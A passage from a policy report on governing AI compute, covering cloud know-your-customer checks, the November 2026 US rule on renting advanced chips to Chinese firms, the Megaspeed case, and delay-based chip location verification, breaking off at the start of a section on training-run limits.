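That is probably true for small rentals. The 24 H100s needed to run Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $35,000 a month. In a month they can perform at most 6 × 10²² operations on 16-bit numbers, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. Egan and Heim's scheme would not cover such a customer. The US draft would if the customer were foreign, but a provider with thousands of small customers could hardly investigate each one.

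Fraud is much harder for a customer who wants to spend $190 million on a training run. The provider can afford to commission a report on the company's owners, as banks do for risky clients, and has a commercial interest in knowing whether the customer can pay. It can also compare how the chips are used with the stated purpose throughout the contract. The checks are therefore most reliable for the large training runs Egan and Heim had in mind, and least reliable against criminals who want to run an existing model.

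Customers might also split their work among several providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) concludes that providers could probably detect this if they shared reports with each other or with a regulator. US competition law may restrict what rival companies can tell each other. But in 2014 the US authorities said that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for compute.

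### Company-owned chips and GPU marketplaces

KYC checks depend on the provider and the customer being separate companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mainly use chips owned by their own companies, and together accounted for just over half of the compute used by the five leading developers at the end of 2025. If Google had to check DeepMind, it would be checking itself and would gain nothing by reporting a violation.

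*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends direct inspections and whistleblower protection where companies train AI on their own chips, and possibly licences for the largest owners of compute. It also recommends closer scrutiny where a provider has invested in its customer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. These measures would cover companies that use their own chips better than KYC checks would, but they require inspectors who understand the technology.

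GPU marketplaces, where companies or private individuals rent out their machines, raise a different problem because the owners may be very small. Someone who rents out a gaming computer overnight can't investigate a customer's shareholders. The marketplace is better placed to do this if it manages the accounts and payments and records the hours. The US draft rule defined cloud services so broadly that a US marketplace would probably have had to verify its foreign customers. A foreign marketplace offering machines outside the US would probably not have been covered.

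Marketplaces that rent out gaming cards are unlikely to host a frontier training run. At 30 per cent of peak speed, it would take about 205,000 RTX 5090s to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, even without the losses from slow connections. These marketplaces are more useful for running or adapting a small open-weight model, which may take only one card. A compute threshold would miss a customer doing this, so a marketplace would have to check everyone or look for other signs of misuse. KYC rules don't apply to people who run the model on their own card, because they aren't renting computing power from anyone.

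## The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies

Identity checks are only useful if a provider has some reason to turn a customer away. Until November 2026, US export law generally did not require foreign data centres to turn away Chinese companies that wanted to rent AI chips. The US had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers could legally log in to the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

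### Why renting didn't count as exporting

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that US export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. The bureau confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant that hardware or software code left the country, but a cloud customer receives only the results of a calculation, and the chip stays where it is.

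Exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there, even if the chips were going to a data centre abroad. But a Singapore firm with no Chinese parent could buy 10,000 NVIDIA chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them all to a developer in Beijing. The developer could then train the same model it would have trained on its own chips.

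Renting also gave Chinese developers better chips than they could buy. US export rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP). Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered licences for sales to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a set limit. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies for this review, but the much faster B300, which Asian data centres rent out, does not.

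There seems to be no reliable public total for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's figure for the chips they own excludes this rented power. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the market for rented computing power in South-East Asia.

### Megaspeed

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA and says some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline shown with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts NVIDIA's chip sales to China in this case at more than $7 billion. The two figures may measure different things. At 2024 prices, $7 billion to $12 billion would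 have bought 220,000 to 480,000 H100s. The real number of chips was probably lower, because newer chips cost more and servers and cables also cost money.

US officials suspect that Megaspeed passed restricted chips on to buyers in China, which would have been illegal without a licence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran NVIDIA chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) mentions billion-dollar prepayments linked to computing rentals. Under the 2009 opinion, renting out chips abroad in this way could be legal, as long as the company that bought them had no Chinese parent. An exporter who sees only the order can't tell whether the chips will be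 rented out abroad or passed on to China, so someone has to visit the data centre and count them.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that the authorities opened their investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list a month later. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies, including an Alibaba subsidiary, to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Exporters now need a licence to supply them, which the department will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a risk of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central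 to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

### Who needs a licence now

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department issued it as an "interim final rule", which applies immediately, before the public comments on it.

The rule controls chips according to their intended use instead of redefining cloud computing as an export. A supplier needs a licence to deliver advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Johnson counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea. A company's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese. The bureau will judge applications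 case by case.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original export. According to Morrison Foerster, a chip remains under US control after a foreign manufacturer has built it into a server. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future deliveries.

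Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved. The Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high and can add others to the list. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports.

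The following invented examples show how the two requirements work.

| Example | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H100s to rent to an AI developer in Beijing | Yes |
| The same data centre buys 500 H100s for that developer and has no other customers from embargoed countries | No |
| The data centre buys 2,000 H100s for a Singapore reseller that serves the Beijing developer | Yes, if the supplier knows about the developer |
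| A Chinese online shop rents 2,000 H100s in Japan only to recommend products | No |
| A Malaysian company buys 50 H100s for its own research | Yes, because of the destination |
| A US company equips its own data centre in Malaysia to serve American customers | No, but someone must file monthly reports |

### What a cluster at the threshold could train

TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 reaches

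1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP therefore corresponds to about 760 H100s. Running at 30 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed for 100 days, they would perform

760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about four times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, but a fiftieth of 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open-weight models at the end of 2024, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula, which a cluster at the threshold could do in under six months. The rule therefore allows Chinese developers to rent enough chips in one place to train a model that would have been good two years ago, but not a frontier model.

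Such a cluster could also run much stronger models than it could train. At three servers per copy, 760 H100s could run 31 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would be enough for research or a small business, but not for a service with millions of users.

Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, and the electricity figures support this. 760 H100s and the equipment around them draw about 1.1 megawatts, at most about a hundredth of what the largest training runs drew in 2025.

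A limit on chips is easier to apply than a limit on training compute, because a supplier can count chips without knowing what the customer does with them. But it doesn't limit how long the customer can use the chips, and in a year the same cluster could perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings. The rule counts "linked data centres" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single unit. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.

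A customer could still try to rent from many unrelated operators. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take 52 clusters just below the threshold if spreading the work caused no loss of efficiency. With the loss that Epoch AI extrapolates for training across separate nodes, it would take more than 130. Connecting the clusters for one run might make them count as linked data centres, but each operator would see only its own part. The difficulty of signing and hiding 130 contracts is probably a better safeguard than that definition.

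### What suppliers have to find out

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A company can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. Chip exporters and data centres therefore have to investigate who owns or controls their customers, whether directly or through other companies.

Suppose a data centre in Thailand rents 2,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore. The data centre has to trace the reseller's owners up to the ultimate parent and ask who the reseller's own customers are, because indirect access counts too. It also has to keep checking after the rental begins, since it may need a licence if the reseller signs a contract with a Chinese developer a year later. These duties resemble the know-your-customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed, but they depend on where a customer comes from rather than on how large a model it could train.

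Companies that move their headquarters will be difficult to classify. A start-up with Chinese founders and investors might move to Singapore and have no parent company in China. It would no longer be Chinese under the headquarters test alone, but the supplier would still have to check how much control the Chinese investors have and judge whether the Singapore office really runs the company.

The exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, is also hard to check. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that such systems don't pose the same threat to national security. But they can need many chips, and those chips can also train language models. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s for recommendations and use 1,000 of them at night for something else. The data centre's operator could look for suspicious patterns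 in power use and network traffic, but would often have to trust the customer. A cautious supplier could ask for regular declarations and a right to inspect the work.

### First effects

Chinese developers expect the rule to delay their new models. Moonshot usually publishes a major release every six months, but people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the interval could grow to a year or longer if the company lost all access to computing power abroad. That is the worst case, since the rule permits small clusters and the US may grant some licences.

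Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source thought the rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation from their models, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown the rule has caused. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If so, better design can make up for some of the missing chips.

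Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. A longer interval between releases could have an even larger effect on open-weight models. If a new Kimi starts three months behind the frontier and its successor comes out six months later, the old model is nine months behind by then. With a year between releases, it would be fifteen months behind. This would give defenders more time to prepare, but American open-weight models would limit the benefit, because Amazon's Ergo is already less than fifteen months behind the frontier.

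The rule also affected the rental market. The price of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), the head of Liquid Compute, which tracks these prices, says that Asian data centres are trying to find American customers for the capacity. A few weeks of prices are weak evidence of the rule's effect, and NVIDIA had put pressure on the market before the rule. It had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

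Large American developers will use an even larger share of the world's compute if they rent the chips that Chinese companies have to give up. The rule would then help a few US companies at the frontier, whether or not it improves national security.

### Doubts about enforcement

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether the government has the capacity to enforce the rule. The Megaspeed case gives some reason for doubt, since the company was blacklisted seventeen months after NVIDIA decided to stop selling to it. The blacklisting also doesn't bring back any chips Megaspeed already has. With a threshold of about one megawatt, inspectors would have to watch far more sites than the 60 or so large ones Liang described.

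The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), although the bureau is responsible for enforcing it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan they had never seen such a case before. This may be a harmless sign of haste, or the bureau may have had reservations.

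NVIDIA can act much faster than the government because it decides who receives its chips. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported on 1 December that, soon after the rule took effect, NVIDIA told partners in South-East Asia it was temporarily halting deliveries. But NVIDIA loses a sale every time it refuses a customer, so the government can't rely on it to look very hard for hidden Chinese owners.

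The US government has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. A government such as Malaysia's could then lose more from one data centre's evasion than the data centre earns, so it has a strong reason to carry out its own inspections. The Business Times reports that Malaysia already plans to alert its data centres to the blacklisted firms.

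The bureau made several claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the firm expects the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites to be central issues.

### Costs for allies and the case for Chinese chips

South-East Asian companies bear much of the burden, although they broke no law by renting chips to Chinese customers. They built many of their data centres expecting Chinese demand, and Garcia Herrero counts the centres' financiers among the losers. Local companies also have to apply for a licence to import advanced chips for purposes unrelated to China.

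The exemption for US companies puts local competitors at a further disadvantage. Microsoft or Google can bring chips into Malaysia without the new country licence, while a Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a decision from Washington. Both would need a licence to serve large Chinese customers, but the American provider will often be able to offer chips to other customers sooner. The rule is meant to restrict China, but it could also increase the hyperscalers' share of computing power in allied and neutral countries.

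Some Americans object that the rule will push China towards its own chips. Chinese developers who rented NVIDIA chips in Malaysia had little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's. If they now spend that money on Chinese chips, the manufacturers can use it to improve them, and China will eventually depend less on chips the US can withhold.

This is a serious risk, but China already had good reasons to build its own chips after the restrictions of 2022, and Johnson notes that it is working on a domestic industry. More demand will not help Chinese chipmakers much until their factories can produce enough chips. Moonshot's expected delay suggests that Chinese chips can't yet replace those the company rents abroad. The rule is therefore likely to slow Chinese developers in the next year or two, but also to weaken American influence later. How soon that influence weakens depends mainly on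 how fast Chinese chip production grows.

### What the rule leaves untouched

The rule doesn't affect Huawei chips in China, or H200s that Chinese companies buy with a licence. It also seems not to cover data centres in the US, because chips that American companies buy and use there are never exported. A Chinese developer might therefore be able to rent chips in Texas that it can no longer rent in Johor, unless other laws or the provider prevent it.

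The rule does not cover access to finished models, so Chinese companies can still try to distil American ones, and only the developers' own safeguards could stop them. The rule also does not apply to a criminal in Europe who rents 24 H100s to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, because neither the customer's country nor the size of the order would require a licence.

The rule also doesn't cover graphics cards in homes, because a home is not a data centre and the owner isn't supplying computing power to a Chinese company. An RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so about 1,800 of them would equal the threshold. But home graphics cards would be a poor substitute for rented chips. By the earlier estimate, a botnet of 100,000 gaming computers would deliver only about a quarter of the useful training compute that a Chinese developer could legally get from a single cluster of 750 H100s.

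## Location checks built into AI chips

The November rule on renting chips works only if suppliers and inspectors know where the chips are. In the Megaspeed case, someone would have had to visit the data centres and count the chips. Some members of Congress want to replace part of this work with signals sent over the internet. If a chip replies to a server within a few thousandths of a second, it can't be far from that server.

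The main reason for building location checks into AI chips is smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a Bloomberg report on 8,000 chips worth $300 million that reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The exporter's paperwork would have looked normal, because the chips did go to India first.

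### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, his version applied to chips in the export classes 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. It would have required exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

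*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central passages of the revised bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as reliably as the techniques of the time allow. It could be software, hardware or a physical check.

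The Commerce Department would choose among different methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and signals that reveal a chip's location. The law would achieve very little if the department accepted statements alone, because a smuggler can easily sign a false one.

Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the audits in the text are "periodic" and warns that a company that knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The warning is sensible, although the quoted words don't stop the Commerce Department from ordering surprise visits. Rehman also thinks a year is too long. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, allows about that long for checks that are feasible in the near term.

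By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, along with a ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and new limits on chipmaking machines. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. He had not signalled support for the measures before, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

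Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure's chances were good. But both chambers still had to vote on the package, and Congress could still drop the measure from it. In 2025 NVIDIA, with White House support, got Congress to drop a similar export measure from that year's defence bill.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In 2025, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for locating chips. It combines operating data from the servers with the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use the results to show the Bureau of Industry and Security which chips they have and where. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) notes that the tool is free.

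On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US. The requirement doesn't cover American cloud companies or foreign firms that buy chips only for their own use. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the announcement has no start date. Before the announcement, cloud companies in Southeast Asia already had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners, according to a report mentioned in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

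Fleet Intelligence so far covers just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA had shipped about 7 million chips of its two latest generations outside China by October 2025, so the tool covers less than 2 per cent of them.

The announcement came a day before Huang was due to appear in Congress. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a departure from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls. A company policy is easier to change than a law, and NVIDIA can punish a customer only by refusing further deliveries, which may not deter a smuggler who already has the chips.

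### How a delay limits the distance

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a reply takes limits how far it can have traveled. A location check based on this limit has five steps.

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark tests the signature against a public key that the manufacturer recorded for this chip. Because the number was random, nobody can have prepared the answer in advance.
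4. The landmark measures how much time passed between sending the number and receiving the signature.
5. It converts that time into the greatest possible distance.

If t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, the distance d can be at most

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. A signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for about 100 km of distance.

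Suppose an exporter has declared that a server is in Johor, in southern Malaysia. One landmark is in Singapore and another is in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away. A valid reply reaches Singapore after 2 milliseconds and Kuala Lumpur after 4:

- Singapore: 100 × 2 = 200 km at most
- Kuala Lumpur: 100 × 4 = 400 km at most

The chip must be inside both circles. The first circle includes islands south-east of Singapore that the second excludes. The area where they overlap still contains Johor, Singapore and part of Sumatra, so the two replies can't show which country the chip is in. They do show that it isn't in China. Even Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

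If a smuggler moves the server to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, the reply takes at least 26 milliseconds. A 26-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 2,600 km of the landmark, which is also true of a chip in Johor. A badly congested connection could cause the same delay for a chip that never left Malaysia. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply is only a reason to look more closely.

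The smuggler could leave a computer in Johor to receive the random number, but this computer would have to forward it to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. It could answer in time only if it had the chip's secret key, so the method depends on keeping that key inside the chip.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed what engineers could build for purposes such as checking a chip's location. NVIDIA already fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture, and the chip checks that its basic software is genuine. NVIDIA designed these features to separate cloud customers from each other, not to resist someone who has the chip in a laboratory. A well-equipped laboratory could probably extract a key, but repeating this for thousands of chips would be very expensive. A software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would be much more useful to smugglers. Ansari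 gives the example of Intel's SGX, a protected area in ordinary processors, where researchers repeatedly found such weaknesses.

The figure of 100 km per millisecond also assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio signals in air are about one and a half times as fast, so a smuggler with a private microwave link could keep a chip farther away than the figure implies. A cautious regulator would allow 150 km per millisecond. In the example, the circles would grow to 300 and 600 km and still be far from China.

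Cables bend and routers add delay, which makes the estimates coarser. Voltgrid News cites a figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, or a third of a millisecond of signal delay. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that signal delay is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and good enough for export controls. It would easily distinguish Johor from Shenzhen but might not distinguish Shenzhen from Hong Kong, both of which US export rules treat as China.

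The equipment is cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining a system with several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, describes a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Those inspections would add the expense of paying inspectors and sending them to the sites.

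### What a check can't show

A successful check shows where a chip is, but not who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which would send the same signal whether it served an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China. If Megaspeed's subsidiary ran chips in Johor for Alibaba, every one of them would have passed a location check. Enforcing the remote-access rule therefore requires customer records as well as locations.

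Location checks also do nothing to stop attackers from using hijacked computers, because the computers don't move. The chips in a hijacked Ray cluster are still in the right building, and a gaming computer in a botnet is still in its owner's home.

A chip that isn't connected to the internet can't respond to a location check. Some legitimate data centres stay offline for security reasons, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill allows for them because inspectors can visit instead. A smuggler could claim the same exemption, so enforcement would still depend on inspections. But if the company refuses a visit or can't produce the chips, the authorities know far more than they do now.

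By the time a location check shows that chips are missing, it is too late to get them back, and a chip in Shenzhen that stops responding to American servers still works. The checks help with the next delivery, because the seller can refuse a customer whose last 2,000 chips have disappeared. That matters for buyers on Megaspeed's scale, who can't get all their chips in one order. CSET similarly argues that checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

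### Registries, usage records and licences that expire

A chip's location is more useful if inspectors also know where the chip should be. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how manufacturers used to have employees accompany a shipment and account for every sealed crate. A registry would track each chip by number throughout its life, recording the new owner and address after every sale. IAPS recommends combining such a registry with delay checks. CSET wants one body to know each chip's intended location even after several resales, so that responsibility doesn't end with the first buyer.

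Other proposals would control what a chip does. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and the table shows the ones closest to location checks.

| Mechanism | What exists | What is missing | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Protected keys on chips such as the H100 | Landmarks and software | Near-term |
| Registry of chips and owners | Serial numbers, customs data | A duty to report resales | Near-term |
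| Records of operations performed | Counters for finding faults | Counters that the owner can't alter | Requires research and development |
| Licences that expire | Intel sells processor features that customers unlock by paying | Secure circuits in AI chips | Requires research and development |
| Limits on links between chips | Fast links within fixed groups of chips | A limit built into the chip | Speculative |

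Chips like the H100 already count their operations, but the owner can access the counters through the chip's basic software. These counters may be good enough for a cooperative cloud company, but they would need their own protection against a government that wants to hide a training run. One design routes all of the chip's data through a second processor in a sealed case. Nobody has yet published how much this would slow the chip down.

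Another design scatters thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each allows a certain amount of computing and then blocks part of the chip until a new licence arrives. A circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them take up

10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

of the transistors on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once engineers add protection against known attacks. In a milder version, a chip whose licence has expired keeps working at 1 per cent of its speed.

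Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for developing on-chip counters, and another four years until enough chips have them. If work began now, enough chips would have counters between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. The second period could be shorter, because new features spread quickly while the world's stock of AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips less than a year old make up about 70 per cent of the stock. But the older chips would still exist, and anyone who wanted to avoid the counters would buy those.

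Limits on the speed of links between chips look the least promising. One proposal would restrict a chip to 1 GB per second outside an approved group, to stop people from building large clusters out of small ones. But the participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates of about 2 GB roughly every 20 minutes, and sending one would take about two seconds at the proposed limit.

### Gaming cards

At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the US should carry a tag showing which country it goes to. Taken literally, that would include gaming cards. The Chip Security Act is narrower, but its original definition still covers some of them.

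Under the US export rules of October 2023, a chip not designed or marketed for data centres is outside the controls on advanced AI chips if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. The table lists peak dense 8-bit speeds in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed | TPP | Above 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 247 | 1,980 | No |
| RTX 5080 | 450 | 3,600 | No |
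| RTX 5090 D, the Chinese version | 594 | 4,750 | No |
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 5,290 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 838 | 6,700 | Yes |
| H100, for comparison | 1,979 | 15,800 | Data-centre chip, controlled in any case |

Only the most expensive cards are above the line, and NVIDIA designed the RTX 5090 D to stay 1 per cent below it. The 2023 rules also treated gaming cards above the line more leniently than data-centre chips. An exporter could notify the Bureau of Industry and Security before shipping the cards to China and go ahead if the bureau did not object, without applying for a full licence.

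Cotton's 2025 version would therefore probably have covered the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 when companies sold them abroad. The Commerce Department could still choose a light check for them, since the committee's text requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate".

Gaming cards would be much harder to track than servers. A server stays at one address for years and is nearly always online, and the company that runs it has staff who can answer questions. A gaming card is sold through a shop to a private buyer, who may later resell it without telling anyone. The owner may also turn it off at night, move it to a new flat or leave it in a cupboard.

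If, for illustration, 1 per cent of the roughly 200 million graphics chips in homes were above the threshold, inspectors would have 2 million to track. If 1 per cent of those stopped responding each month, for whatever reason, the system would produce 20,000 alarms a month. Almost all would be false, and a correct one would lead to a card with less than half the 8-bit speed of an H100. The same effort spent on servers could uncover thousands of chips at a single address.

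It would make more sense to monitor wholesale orders of gaming cards. Anyone equipping a data centre with them has to buy thousands, and an order that large leaves records before the cards are distributed. Ordinary owners could then be left alone, which would also avoid the worst privacy problem, a government-approved list of where millions of people keep their computers.

### Objections from industry and from China

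In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's summary, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said to him in technical discussions that of course they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Foster has an interest in saying so, but the 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence are evidence for his account. The association has a better case on reliability, because a tool that works for willing customers may fail against smugglers.

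Privacy is a smaller problem for data centres than for homes. An exporter already has a data centre's address, so a location accurate to 32 km adds little. The operating data that Fleet Intelligence collects could be more sensitive, since it might show a supplier how busy its customers are. CSET recommends that an independent body certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the servers used for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. If NVIDIA ran them, for example, it would have to report its own customers.

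NVIDIA's public position used to be "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act forbids such things, but the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. A company could still add such a mechanism voluntarily, and a later law could require one.

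Answering a signal doesn't by itself give anyone control over a chip. But the software that answers would give attackers one more program to search for flaws, and it would run in data centres all over the world. Keeping it small and letting outsiders inspect the code would reduce the risk.

Such assurances may not convince Beijing. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied having any. A few weeks later, Reuters revealed that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices were in the shipments, not in the chips' circuits, but a Chinese buyer has little reason to care about the difference. When Congress moved the three chip bills towards the defence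 package in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

This distrust hardly matters for smuggled chips, because their buyers wouldn't cooperate anyway. It matters more in countries that buy chips legally and can choose between suppliers. A government in the Gulf or South-East Asia may accept a signal showing that its chips are where it said they would be. It is much less likely to accept chips that stop working when the US government doesn't renew a licence, and Huawei would be willing to sell it alternatives.

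Expiring licences would also create a new danger for everyone else, because anyone who held or stole the signing keys could switch off data centres anywhere in the world. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to approve such a shutdown jointly, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

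## Proposals to register clusters and limit training runs

A chip registry needs a rule about whose chips belong in it, and governments also have to decide at what size they want to know about a training run. A limit on training runs applies to the developer, wherever the chips are. A cluster is a group of chips that are in the same place or work together, and its owner is subject to any limit on clusters, whatever the chips compute.

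### Limits on training runs

The table compares two laws and a proposed treaty. The costs are based on an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100, running at 30 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed.

| Limit | Source | What happens above it | Rent for a run of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
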